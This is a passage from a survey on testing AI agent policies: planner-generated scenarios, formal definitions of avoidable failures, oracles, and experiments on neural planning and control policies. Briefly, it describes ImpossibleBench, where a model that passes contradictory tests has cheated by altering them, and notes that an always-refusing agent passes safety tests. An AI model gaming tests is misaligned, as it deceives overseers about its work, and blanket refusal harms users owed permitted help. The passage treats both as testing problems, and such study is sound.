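The hand correction makes it harder to tell what the learner contributed. A guarantee like the one Juba and colleagues proved for SAM applies only to the model as learned. Once a person deletes a precondition that looks unnecessary, the plans are only as reliable as that person's knowledge of the game. The planning time is also uninformative, since almost any planner is fast on a model with four actions.

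The example is a proof of concept showing that the chain from log to model to plan to running game can work at least once. Balyo and colleagues do not report the number of bugs found, and they did not compare the workflow with hand-written scripts or human testers. It is also unclear whether learning saved any modelling work, but they planned user studies to compare the workflow with writing the model from scratch.

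### From an action model to test scenarios

Balyo and colleagues propose four uses for such a model, each requiring a different planner query: checking whether a player can complete the game, generating random scenarios, finding dead ends, and proving that no shortcut exists.

In a hypothetical game, the player stands outside a castle with one coin, which can buy either a key or a loaf of bread. The key opens the gate, and the player wins by getting inside.

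| Test | What the planner searches for | Result in this game |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | a plan from the start to "inside the castle" | buy the key, open the gate |
| Random scenario | a plan from the start to a randomly chosen state | for "has bread", buy the bread |
| Dead end | a reachable state with no plan to "inside the castle" | the state after buying the bread |
| Shortcut | a plan to "inside the castle" that never buys the key | none |

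Choosing the goal of a random scenario by picking facts at random works poorly because many combinations are impossible. In this game, for example, the player can never have both the key and the bread. A tester can avoid such goals by taking a random walk through the model and using the final state as the goal, since the walk shows that this state is reachable in the model.

A dead end is a state that the player can reach from the start but from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. The castle game has only four reachable states, so a program can check them all. But the number of possible states doubles with each true-or-false fact and exceeds a billion with 30 facts. In a larger game, a tester would have to sample states and run the planner from each one.

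To look for shortcuts, the tester can delete "buy key" from the model and ask for a plan to get inside the castle. If the game also let the player climb the wall, the planner would return that route, and a designer could decide whether it should exist. If the planner searches every reachable state and finds no plan, every winning route in the model includes buying the key, but a search that runs out of time doesn't establish this.

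A tester can run a plan in the game to see whether it works. If the planner reports that no plan exists, the tester has nothing to run, and the report may be wrong when the model is learned. A later section explains why.

### Choosing start states and goals

The most reliable start state is one that the system is already in. In Balyo, Barktá|

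## When a failure is the agent's fault: definitions and proofs

In the castle game, a player who has spent the only coin on bread can never enter the castle. If a tester starts an AI agent in that state and tells it to enter, the agent will fail, as any agent would, so the failure is no evidence of a fault in this agent. A search for failures finds such states easily because every attempt from them fails.

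Published benchmarks have the same problem. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on tasks they carry out on a computer's command line. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that every agent had failed. Of these, 78 had a working reference solution and no visible fault in the test set-up. The other 47 needed repair, exclusion or more evidence before anyone could treat the failures as a sign of difficulty.

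Earlier work on testing decision-making systems mostly searched for runs that ended in failure, which makes sense only if a well-designed agent can always avoid failing. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) also required that some other policy do better from the same state.

### The definition of a bug

A policy π is the function by which an agent chooses its next action from the current state. A testing objective turns the agent's performance into a number. Write V^π(s) for the value the agent achieves from state s, and V\*(s) for the best value that any policy could achieve from there. Then s is a bug in π if

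|V^π(s) − V\*(s)| > 0.

The size of this difference is called the gap. Steinmetz and colleagues mainly study two objectives. The qualitative objective gives a run the value 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so a bug is a state from which the agent fails even though a plan exists. The quantitative objective gives a run its cost as the value, or infinity if it never reaches the goal. A state is then also a bug if the agent reaches the goal from it at a higher cost than necessary.

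In the castle game, the state after buying the bread is not a bug in any agent, because the best achievable value there is 0. The start state is a bug in an agent that buys the bread. If an agent walks twice around the castle before buying the key, the start state is not a bug under the qualitative objective, but it is one under the quantitative objective if walking has a cost.

The test objective can differ from the one the agent was trained on. A developer can't reasonably expect a learned policy to find the optimal route every time, but may still require it to reach the goal. For an agent at a refund desk, an unnecessary database query matters much less than an unprocessed refund, so the qualitative objective of reaching the goal is usually the better fit.

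Researchers who train agents in generated environments call the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance regret, and use it to choose the environments. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, note that choosing high-regret environments avoids both those that are too easy and those that are impossible. In both kinds, the agent already does about as well as possible.

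Calling a state a bug means that something goes wrong somewhere after it, though the agent's next action may be good. The definition concerns the whole run because looking only for individual bad decisions can miss real failures. Suppose two rooms each have a door to the goal and a door to the other room, and moves cost nothing. An agent that walks from the first room to the second loses nothing, since it can still reach the goal from there, and the same is true if it walks back. Each choice belongs to some policy that reaches the goal, yet an agent that makes both walks back and forth forever.

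### Why deciding it is as hard as planning

An agent that only ever waits fails from every state in which the goal does not already hold. Such a state is a bug exactly when a plan exists that reaches the goal from it. A procedure that could recognise every bug in every agent would therefore also decide which planning problems have a solution.

A similar construction works for cost. If we add to the model an artificial action that reaches the goal at cost k, and the agent always uses it, then the start state is a bug exactly when some plan costs less than k. One could therefore find the minimum plan cost by varying k.

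This is a problem because developers have the most reason to train a policy where planning is too slow. Testers therefore use oracles that miss some bugs but never report false ones.

### A confirmed bug needs something better than the agent's run

Such an oracle can work with bounds on V\*(s), which are often easier to compute than V\*(s) itself. For the quantitative objective, where lower is better, no plan can achieve a value below the lower bound h(s). Planners routinely compute such a bound by solving a simplified version of the problem. The best plan's value is at most the upper bound H(s), so the value of any working plan can serve as H(s).

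If H(s) < V^π(s), then s is a bug with a gap of at least V^π(s) − H(s), because V\*(s) ≤ H(s). For example, if the agent reaches the goal at a cost of 12 and a known plan costs 9, the best plan costs at most 9, so the agent's cost is at least 3 above the optimum.

Now suppose nobody knows a plan, but a calculation shows that every plan costs at least 7. The best plan may cost 7, or it may cost 12, in which case the agent did everything right. The lower bound therefore doesn't prove that the agent was at fault, even if it is far below 12.

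In general, suppose the upper bound is no better than the agent's run, so H(s) ≥ V^π(s). The optimum can't be worse than the agent's own run, so h(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ V^π(s). Both bounds are then consistent with V\*(s) = V^π(s), in which case s is not a bug. An oracle that reported a bug on this evidence would sometimes be wrong. A tester who has only bounds therefore needs an upper bound better than what the agent achieved to confirm a bug, which in practice means finding a better solution.

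Lower bounds can still show that the agent is not at fault. If every plan costs at least 12, a run that costs 12 is optimal. If the simplified problem has no solution, neither does the real one, so the tester can discard the state. When generating test states, Steinmetz and colleagues skip actions that lead to states that a quick check proves unsolvable.

A scenario built by a planner comes with a plan from the start state to the goal. If that plan works in the real system, it supplies the upper bound without further search. This condition matters a great deal when the action model is learned, because the model may be wrong and the plan may fail.

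When the test state comes from another source, the better solution must too. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, which generates random environments and tasks and gives each task to a search program that is independent of the agent. The program has no action model and tries out actions in a simulator. In one test domain, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. If the program finds a safe path and the agent walks into the lava, Mehta and colleagues blame the agent. If the program finds none, they blame the environment. The first verdict is more secure, because finding a path proves that the task can be done. When the program finds none, a safe path may still exist beyond the search's depth limit.

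The better run can also come from another policy. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, use earlier versions of the same agent, which training produces anyway. An earlier version only needs to do better from some state along the agent's run. Suppose the agent's run has a total cost of 12, with 4 before it reaches a state t and 8 after. If an earlier version can get from t to the goal at a cost of 5, then following the agent to t and the earlier version from there gives a run with a cost of 9.

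The same reasoning shows that bugs spread backwards along a run. Let the agent go from state s to state t by an action of cost c, and let t be a bug. Then

V\*(s) ≤ c + V\*(t) < c + V^π(t) = V^π(s),

so s is a bug too, and so is every state before it on that run.

### Why a second state adds nothing to the bounds

Testers often generate a state s by taking random steps from a known state s₀. If the gap is wider at s than at s₀, it cannot be zero at s, so s must be a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that comparing bounds on the two states never helps a tester who lacks a good plan for s, because whenever the upper and lower bounds show that the gap has widened, the upper bound on s alone is already better than the agent's run.

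To see why, suppose the agent's cost to reach the goal is 6 from s₀ and 12 from s. Its cost has risen by 6, so the tester has to show that the optimal cost rose by less. The bounds only guarantee that the optimal cost rose by at most H(s) − h(s₀). Since the agent itself reaches the goal from s₀ at a cost of 6, h(s₀) is at most 6. If H(s) is 12 or more, the difference is therefore at least 6 and the attempt fails. It can succeed only if H(s) is below 12, but then H(s) alone proves that the agent's cost from s is not optimal, and s₀ is unnecessary. In the remaining case, the bounds imply that s is easier than s₀ by more than the agent saves there, and a similar chain of inequalities shows that s₀ is again unnecessary.

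The theorem covers bounds on each state separately, but not knowledge of how the two states are connected. Suppose the tester reached s from s₀ in two moves, and the agent can undo each one at a cost of 1. Going back to s₀ and continuing as the agent does from there costs 2 + 6 = 8, which is less than 12, so s is a bug. If the agent can repair the effects of every action, every state reachable from a solvable state is also solvable, so every failure to reach the goal is a bug.

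### Easier and harder versions of a state

Few systems let an agent undo everything, but it is more common for one state to be easier than another. A tester can use that relation for metamorphic testing, which compares several runs, as the previous section described for chatbots. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applied this to agents. State t relaxes state s if, for every policy starting in s, some policy starting in t succeeds whenever the first one does. If the agent does worse from t than from s, t is a bug.

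One test environment is a two-lane highway on which the agent has to avoid other cars. Removing a car makes the state easier, because the agent could make the same driving decisions as before with fewer cars in its way. If the agent gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, it could have avoided the crash.

Traffic is partly random, so the proof uses probabilities. Let P^π(s) be the probability that the agent fails from s, and P\*(s) the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If the agent fails more often from t, then

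P^π(t) > P^π(s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t).

The second step holds because no policy fails less often than the minimum, and the third holds because t relaxes s. So some policy fails less often from t than the agent does.

Estimating these probabilities takes many runs. A variant that needs fewer runs compares one run from each state, with the same random seed for both so that the other cars behave according to the same random numbers. But a failure under one seed does not always mean the policy is bad. If the agent takes a gap that is safe 99 times in 100 and the seed produces the unsafe case, another policy may avoid the failure under that seed by making a choice that is worse on average. Eniser and colleagues accept the single-seed comparison as a practical approximation.

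They also advise making only small changes to a state. If t is much easier than s, even a poor agent will probably succeed from t, so the comparison won't reveal a failure.

This reasoning holds only if t really is easier. For example, removing a parked car makes the road harder if the car was shielding the agent from cross traffic. A tester who overlooked this would blame the agent for an unavoidable crash.

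Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, look for wasted effort by household agents in a simulator. In their opening example, an agent told to go to the toilet wandered through several rooms and took 367 steps. When they gave it an intermediate destination as well, it took 113. The route with the detour still ends at the toilet, so it also solves the original task, and the first run was at least 254 steps too long. Another of their tests tightens the condition for success, for instance by asking the agent to pick up a pillow instead of just finding it. An agent that has picked up the pillow has also found it, so the harder task should never take fewer steps. In both tests, the second run provides a better solution to the first task, as the bound argument requires.

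### Dominance functions

"Easier" is a coarse relation, since most pairs of states are neither clearly easier nor harder in every respect. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, replace it with a number. A dominance function D assigns to two states s and t a value such that

D(s, t) ≤ V\*(s) − V\*(t)

whenever s is solvable. If D(s, t) is 3, then t is easier than s by at least 3. If it is −2, then t may be harder than s, but by no more than 2. A value of minus infinity means that the function has no information about the pair.

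Suppose t is harder than s by at most 2, and the agent needs 5 steps from s and 9 from t. Because the agent solves s in 5 steps, the best plan for s takes at most 5. The best plan for t therefore takes at most 5 + 2 = 7. The agent took 9, so t is a bug with a gap of at least 2. If the agent had needed 7 steps from t, this comparison would not have shown whether t is a bug.

In general, t is a bug if the agent solves s and

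V^π(s) − V^π(t) < D(s, t),

which in the example reads 5 − 9 < −2. When D is positive, the criterion can catch an agent that performs equally on both states. If t is easier by at least 3 and the agent needs 8 steps from each, it has failed to take advantage of the easier start.

This does not contradict the theorem about second states, because D directly bounds the difference between two optimal costs, and separate bounds on s and t do not contain that information. Combined with the agent's run from s, D gives a new upper bound of 7 on the optimal cost from t, which confirms the bug in the ordinary way. Unusually, nobody has to write down the plan, because the bound guarantees that a plan of at most seven steps exists.

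Eisenhut and colleagues compute D automatically from the action model. Their program divides the state variables into groups, computes a dominance function for each group and adds up the results. It computes the functions once per planning problem, and comparing two states then takes only a few additions. To find a partner for t, the program changes one variable at a time and keeps the variants for which D is finite. It can also stop a run early. If the run from t takes 9 steps and D is −2, the run from s is useful only if it takes fewer than 7 steps, so the program stops it at 7.

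A second version of the oracle stores the best upper bound found so far for each state and passes improvements on to related states. If a planner later finds a 4-step plan for s, the bound on t drops from 7 to 6 and the proven gap grows to 3. Plans from a search matter because comparing the agent's own runs detects only inconsistency. For example, an agent that takes 50 steps from both s and t passes the comparison even though 5 would be enough.

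### What the agent could not have known

All these proofs compare the agent with a policy that sees the complete state. Steinmetz and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent's input is a state. A language-model agent instead reads messages and tool replies, which may omit facts that the planner uses, so the existence of a plan doesn't prove that the agent could have known to follow it.

The household example is open to this objection. An agent that doesn't know where the toilet is has to search for it, and a sensible search can take 367 steps if it begins in the wrong rooms. The intermediate destination may have led the agent past the right door. The agent didn't necessarily reason badly, even though the long route was worse than the short one.

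Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, separate the two components of such a loss. Let o be everything the agent has observed, and c(s, a) the expected cost of taking action a when the true state is s. The irreducible regret is

min_a E[c(s, a) | o] − E[min_a c(s, a) | o].

The first term is the lowest expected cost for an agent that must choose one action knowing only o. The second is the expected cost for an agent that sees the true state before choosing. Any further loss is excess regret, which a better agent could have avoided.

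At a hypothetical refund desk, 70 per cent of the customers who look alike to the agent are verified. The penalty is 10 for refusing a verified customer or refunding an unverified one. Always refunding gives an average penalty of 3, and always refusing gives 7. Someone who could see each customer's status would incur no penalty, so the irreducible regret is 3. An agent that always refunds makes the best choice it can with what it sees, yet by the definition of a bug it has one in every state with an unverified customer. A tester who tried only unverified customers would therefore record a failure in every test.

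The verdict changes if the agent can look up the customer's status at a cost of 1. Looking it up and then acting correctly has a total cost of 1 in every case, so the irreducible regret falls to 1. An agent that refunds without checking still has an average regret of 3, and the excess of 2 is the agent's fault.

Meng and colleagues prove that the irreducible regret is zero exactly when a single action is optimal in every state consistent with the observations (apart from a set of states with probability zero). For example, if the desk refunds both gifts and ordinary orders, an agent loses nothing by being unable to tell them apart.

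A test generator that ignores the distinction can keep producing useless tests. Beukman and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze where the goal is at the left or right end and the agent cannot see which. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so guessing earns 0 on average and the regret is 1. In ordinary mazes the regret is at most 0.9, so a generator that always picks the highest regret will keep producing T-shaped mazes, even though the agent can learn nothing more from them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits the expected regret in the same way for a mixture of environments that the agent cannot tell apart.

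The tester's simplest response is to give the agent every fact that the planner's plan depends on, but this tests an easier task than the real one. Alternatively, the tester can require a plan that begins by gathering the information it needs, such as by looking up the customer, and that works in every state compatible with what the agent has seen. The agent can fairly be blamed for failing to match such a plan. Where neither option is practical, the tester can run the agent on all the states that look the same to it and compare its average performance with the best average that a single policy could achieve on them.

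Comparing two of the agent's own runs weakens the objection, because the agent succeeded from s using only the information it had in that run. Suppose the same actions that work from s also work from t. A deterministic agent that received the same observations in both runs would take the same actions and succeed in both. If it fails from t, it must have observed something different and changed its actions in response. That change led to the failure, although it may have been a reasonable response to an ambiguous observation.

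### When finishing the task is the failure

A planner uses only the rules in its action model. Suppose a company forbids refunds to unverified customers, but its software doesn't check whether customers are verified. If the goal is a state in which an unverified customer's order is refunded, the planner will return a one-step plan. If the agent correctly refuses, the start state counts as a bug under the qualitative objective, and retraining the agent on these results would teach it to break the rule.

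The remedy is to change what the oracle checks. Steinmetz and colleagues already allow an objective that scores a run 1 if it avoids a stated failure and 0 otherwise. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) develops this case for actions with several possible outcomes. In that paper, a state is safe if some policy starting there never enters a forbidden state, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A safe state is a bug if the agent's policy can lead from it to a forbidden state. For example, it is a bug if the agent accelerates towards a wall, but not if another object crashes into the agent's car and no driver could have prevented it.

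In the second case, every earlier state on the run is also a bug, including the corner the car turned 27 steps before. Jain and colleagues therefore also define a fault as a decision taken in a safe state that can lead to a state from which no policy is safe. Here, the fault is the decision after which avoiding the wall was no longer certain. They also consider how much the agent would have to change. If a policy that departs from the agent's choices at most once on any run is safe, correcting one decision per run would have been enough.

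This objective barely depends on the goal. A run ends when it reaches the goal, but a policy that loops forever without entering a forbidden state is also safe. The experiments suggest that this helps make safety quicker to decide than optimal cost. It also means that an agent that refuses every request passes every test. A tester who wants the agent to be both useful and obedient has to use the planner to search for a plan that reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state, and judge the run by whether one exists.

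| | A plan within the rules exists | No plan within the rules exists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the goal within the rules | correct | cannot happen |
| Agent breaks a rule | bug | bug, if it could have stopped |
| Agent stops without reaching the goal | bug | correct |

The right-hand column gives unsolvable scenarios a use. ImpossibleBench consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification or each other, so no correct program can pass them. In the version that *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses, the model is told to flag such contradictions and not to modify the tests, so a model that passes has cheated.

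Even here, someone has to check that the scenario is unsolvable for the intended reason. In the benchmark's larger part, two groups of 348 tasks had altered tests. The paper excluded 54 tasks from one group and 66 from the other because the alteration had broken the test file, in some cases by stopping it from compiling.

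## Experiments on neural network policies

Researchers have tried these definitions on neural networks that solve planning benchmarks, play simple games or control simulated machines. The experiments differ mainly in how much the tester knows about the environment. In some, the tester has the exact planning model, in one, a program learns a model from recorded runs, and in others, the tester has only a simulator and a score.

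### Random walks through a correct model

Steinmetz and colleagues tested Action Schema Networks (ASNets), neural networks designed for planning. An ASNet trained on one domain, such as stacking blocks, can run on any problem in that domain. The network gives every action a probability, and the tested policy always takes the most probable action that the current state allows.

The experiments covered ten domains. The developers of ASNets had trained two of the policies, and Steinmetz and colleagues trained the other eight. The experiments used only the 237 of 415 problems that the policy could solve from the initial state, because elaborate tests aren't needed to show that a policy is bad.

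The test states came from fuzzing, which makes random or guided changes to known states. The generator starts with a pool of test states containing only the problem's initial state, then repeats three steps.

1. It picks a random state from the pool and a walk length between one and five.
2. It takes that many steps from the state, skipping any action after which a quick check proves the goal unreachable.
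3. It adds the final state to the pool if that state contains a pair of facts that no state in the pool has yet contained together.

The generator stops at 200 states or after five hours. Later walks start where earlier ones ended, so the pool can spread much further than five steps.

In the plain version, every permitted action is equally likely. In the steered version, the generator first runs the policy from each possible next state, then picks a state with probability proportional to the length of its run. A state from which the policy needs 30 steps is three times as likely to be picked as one from which it needs 10. If the policy fails from a state, the generator considers that state for the pool and ends the walk there, because more failures right next to it would teach the tester little.

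The table gives the share of test states that were goal-reaching bugs, meaning states from which the policy failed although a plan existed. The last column shows how many of the failures found by steered walks were avoidable.

| Domain | Bugs, plain walks | Bugs, steered walks | Avoidable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8.5% | 64.4% | 100% |
| Satellite | 16.9% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Scanalyzer | 4.0% | 28.5% | 100% |
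| Storage | 21.0% | 44.5% | 100% |
| Transport | 17.7% | 50.9% | 100% |
| VisitAll | 79.9% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Floortile | 4.1% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 5.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Spanner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gripper | 0% | 0% | no failures |

Steering helped a great deal in the first five domains, where every state is solvable and every failure is therefore due to the policy. The results were quite different in Floortile, Matching Blocksworld and Spanner, which have dead ends. In Spanner, a worker walks one way along a path and has to pick up tools on the way, so a random walk that leaves a needed tool behind can no longer reach the goal. The average Spanner pool contained 143 states, and the policy solved three of them. Simply counting failures would have given about 140 per problem, even though all of them were unavoidable.

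Dead ends probably also explain why steering made results worse in Matching Blocksworld. The steered generator collects states from which the policy fails. If most of these states are dead ends that the quick check misses, they fill the pool and leave less room for real bugs. Steinmetz and colleagues could see this only because they wrote an exact solvability test by hand for each of the three domains.

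A policy can also reach the goal suboptimally. In Gripper, the ASNet reached the goal from every test state, but at least 90 per cent of those states had a lower-cost plan.

Two of the oracles in the experiments work in any planning domain. The first uses Aras, a program that takes the policy's plan and searches for a better one. The second tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy continue from the resulting state. Neither consistently flagged more states than the other. In Blocksworld, the two-step oracle flagged 49 per cent of the states that the policy solved and Aras flagged 20 per cent. In Gripper, the two-step oracle flagged 15 per cent and Aras 90 per cent. An oracle that undoes the random walk and restarts the policy from the earlier state never flagged more than 5 per cent.

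The two-step oracle's results also hint at how serious the failures are. It confirmed 98 per cent of the goal-reaching bugs in Transport but only 20 per cent in VisitAll. In nearly all of the Transport cases, then, the same policy would have succeeded after one or two different opening moves.

The novelty rule in step 3 hardly changed the share of test states that were bugs, but it made the bugs more varied. Without the rule, 56 per cent of the Transport test states were bugs, and they formed on average about one connected region per problem. With the rule, 51 per cent were bugs, and they formed almost six regions per problem. Counting bugs alone would have made the test set generated without the rule look better, although it was less informative.

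Testing took hours because a single ASNet decision typically took at least 0.2 seconds and many runs had hundreds of steps. Steered walks were slower to find their first bug because they need many policy runs, but given enough time they usually overtook plain walks.

All these experiments used the symbolic model mainly to judge the tests. They also used it to give the generator the possible actions and to rule out some dead ends, but none used a planner to choose where a test should start or to construct a route to an interesting situation.

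### Faster oracles

Eisenhut and colleagues compared oracles on 195 problems, using the same policies except those for Spanner. Each oracle had four hours per problem to judge up to 200 states from plain random walks.

They tried both of their oracles based on dominance functions. In Gripper, the oracle that compares each test state with altered versions of it (at most ten here) flagged 11 per cent of the states. The oracle that stores cost bounds flagged 33 per cent, and 84 per cent when it could also search up to 1,000 states for each test. The same search without the stored bounds flagged 64 per cent, so the bounds and the search complement each other.

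The best all-round oracle combined stored bounds with Aras and a planner. In five of the nine domains, its bug percentage was within 0.3 percentage points of that for all oracles together. The exception was Blocksworld, where it flagged 35 per cent and the crude two-step oracle flagged 60 per cent.

Stored bounds were also faster. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, a search-based oracle eventually found more bugs, but it took over half an hour to catch up. Someone debugging interactively may prefer the quicker oracle, even if it misses some bugs.

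Sievers and colleagues also used ASNets to test their oracle, which compares a policy with its own earlier versions. An earlier version can help even if it never reaches the goal, because it may take a shorter path between two intermediate states and the method can switch between versions at any point. Alone, this oracle was competitive with the best existing ones, and combining it with them gave the strongest results in the evaluation.

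### The limits of steering

Steering by the cost of the policy's run has an obvious weakness, since a long run may only mean that the goal is far away. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, tried to steer by the shape of the run instead. Let C(i, j) be the cost of the policy's run from its i-th state to its j-th, d(s, t) the estimated cost of the cheapest route from s to t, and h(s) the estimated cost from s to the goal. They computed three scores, each maximised over all pairs of states on the run with i before j:

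- detour: C(i, j) − d(sᵢ, sⱼ)
- loop: C(i, j) − d(sⱼ, sᵢ)
- surface: C(i, j) − (h(sᵢ) − h(sⱼ))

Suppose the policy takes nine steps to get from one state to another. If a direct route takes three, the detour score is 6. If a single step would lead from the second state back to the first, the run has almost closed a loop and the loop score is 8. If the second state is only two steps closer to the goal than the first, the surface score is 7.

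If the distances were exact, these scores would nearly be oracles. A positive detour score at a solvable state would prove that the state is a bug. If the run reaches the goal, subtracting the surface score from the run's cost would give the exact cost of the best plan. But exact distances are as hard to compute as optimal plans, so the generator uses a standard planning estimate, which assumes that actions never delete facts.

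The experiments covered ASNets in twelve domains and graph neural networks, another type of policy, in six. One of the ASNet domains, Beluga, is a simplified version of an Airbus task in which aircraft parts are unloaded from a transport plane, stored in racks and sent to the factory in the required order. The generator had an hour to find up to 100 states per problem, and the combined oracle described above checked them. The table shows the percentage of test states confirmed as bugs in six of the eighteen cases.

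| Domain and policy | Plain | Run cost | Detour | Surface | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, ASNet | 35.9 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| Woodworking, ASNet | 55.6 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 75.9 |
| Elevator, ASNet | 75.0 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| Floortile, ASNet | 11.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Delivery, graph network | 18.2 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| VisitAll, graph network | 41.3 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 58.6 |

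At least one of the new scores beat both older methods in twelve of the eighteen cases, but usually by a small margin. No score was best in every case. In Floortile, which has dead ends, plain walks did best.

Exact distances didn't consistently help either. On the smaller set of states where they could be computed, they raised the detour score's result in Scanalyzer from 63 to 89 per cent and the surface score's in Floortile from 4 to 31, but lowered the detour score's in Elevator from 77 to 74. Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further work on such scores will improve results much. One likely reason is that a score only helps the generator choose among the next few states of a short walk. Even perfect information about neighbouring states doesn't lead the walk to a faulty region reachable only by a particular sequence of twenty actions. A planner could find such a sequence if the tester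 knows which situation to ask for.

Results like these apply only to one trained network and can't be generalized to the architecture. In Gripper, the oracles flagged 84 per cent of the test states as bugs in 2023, but found no bugs a year later with a new implementation of ASNets.

### Locating the bad decision

A developer can't tell from a list of bug states which decision to correct, so Jain and colleagues also tried to locate faults, the decisions after which safety was no longer certain. In one of their environments, a truck drives along a line and must not pass either end, but braking sometimes fails. Other environments included an n-puzzle, Beluga and four control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The policies were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

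Here the generator leaves all decisions to the policy and chooses only the outcomes. It estimates how far each outcome is from the forbidden condition and favours the nearest, so the truck's brakes tend to fail near the end of the line. In most domains with random outcomes, this method found many more forbidden runs than choosing outcomes at random. In Blocksworld, neither method found any in 1,000 attempts.

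A search then checks each state on such a run to see whether other decisions could have avoided the forbidden condition. The search took a fraction of a second for almost all states, often because it quickly found a harmless loop.

The program locates the fault by working backwards along the run and storing its earlier answers. It found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the test runs, and nearly always exactly one. Checking for a fault can take longer than confirming a bug, because the program has to rule out every alternative after the bad decision.

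### Reaching test states with a learned automaton

Few agents outside research come with an exact planning model. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) introduced CASTLE, which learns a model of the environment from recorded runs. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) reports how to use such models to test agents. Of the experiments on neural policies, this one comes closest to learning a model from logs and planning tests with it, but the model is an automaton (states connected by transitions) without PDDL-style preconditions or effects.

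The environments are standard control problems. In Lunar Lander, the agent must land a spacecraft between two flags, and eight real numbers describe the state. The exact same state almost never occurs twice, so an automaton with a separate state for each recorded one would have hundreds of thousands of states. CASTLE avoids building such a large automaton.

1. It records 2,500 runs of a trained agent.
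2. It reduces each state to the few numbers that best predict the agent's action, and groups similar states into clusters, 1,024 of them for Lunar Lander.
3. It arranges the recorded sequences of clusters and actions in a tree, then merges nodes whose continuations show no statistically significant difference. The recorded frequencies become the probabilities of the transitions.
4. It computes the policy most likely to reach the goal in this model, runs it in the real environment, adds the new runs to the data and learns the model again.

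Step 4 was repeated 15 to 25 times with 50 runs each, and the final models had between 213 and 1,122 states. Their quality can be measured much like a PDDL model's, by checking whether their plans work. In Lunar Lander, the computed policy landed successfully in 81 per cent of runs when a person had helped choose the relevant numbers, and in 35 per cent when step 2 was fully automatic.

For testing, Muškardin first looked for situations where the choice of action matters. One of the two agents under test estimates the future reward of every action, so a large gap between its best and worst estimates in a state means that a mistake there would greatly reduce the expected reward. Muškardin added up these gaps over 1,000 runs to find the ten most important clusters in each environment.

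CASTLE then refined the model with one of these clusters as the goal and computed a policy to reach it. In each test, this policy controls the environment until it reaches the cluster, and then the agent takes over. If the agent crashes the craft or runs out of time, it fails the test. If the computed policy never reaches the cluster, the test is inconclusive. The two agents took turns until a statistical test found a significant difference between their failure rates at the 5 per cent level, up to a limit of 8,000 tests per cluster.

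One agent came from the training algorithm DQN and the other from PPO, both widely used.

| Environment | Usual score, DQN | Usual score, PPO | Clusters with a significant difference | Agent that failed more there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 280 | 283 | 8 of 10 | PPO |
| Cartpole | 200 | 200 | 6 of 10 | DQN |

The agents in each pair would have scored about the same in an ordinary evaluation. In Lunar Lander, the agent with the slightly higher score was less reliable in difficult situations.

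The procedure checks for a difference after each test and stops at the first significant result, so it will report differences between equally good agents more often than its 5 per cent significance level suggests. But within each environment, all the differences favour the same agent. If the eight in Lunar Lander were accidental and independent, the probability of this would be 2 · (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8 per cent. For the six in Cartpole, it would be about 3 per cent. The overall difference is therefore more convincing than the result for any single cluster.

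A real difference in failure rates also shows that some failures were avoidable, and so count as bugs. Both agents take over from the same mixture of states, so if one fails less often, the other could have done better from at least some of those states, though the comparison does not identify which. If both agents fail equally often, the comparison does not show whether the failures were avoidable, since failure may have been inevitable or both agents may have the same fault.

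The Lunar Lander tests used the fully automatic model. Its own policy landed only about a third of the time, but this was good enough because the model was needed only to guide the craft into a certain region. The agent's part of the test ran in the real simulator, which also determined the result. Errors in the model therefore usually made a test inconclusive rather than producing a false report of failure.

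CASTLE also needs a fixed list of possible actions, so it can't yet handle continuous steering. Its clusters come from states that agents actually visited, so CASTLE can't target a situation missing from the recordings. The clusters also have no meaning that a person could use in a request, so a tester can ask for cluster 385 but not for "low, fast and drifting to the left". A PDDL goal, by contrast, consists of named facts.

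### Testing with only a simulator

In search-based testing, the tester runs the agent from many start states, scores each run by how likely it seems to lead to failure, and keeps changing the highest-scoring ones. This needs no model of the environment. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source tool for this and other kinds of testing. The tool wraps around a simulator and intercepts its two basic operations, resetting the environment and taking a step. A tester can change the reset to choose start states that the simulator normally doesn't let users set, and change the step to add noise to what the agent observes. The tool also logs the runs and supports several agents at once. It can use the language model GPT-4 to read the simulator's source code, pick out settings such as gravity or pole length, and write tests that vary them.

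Gross and colleagues illustrate search-based testing with a spaceship that has to land from an unusual height with little fuel. If there is too little fuel, no pilot could land, so the tool's user still has to supply an oracle that recognises avoidable failures.

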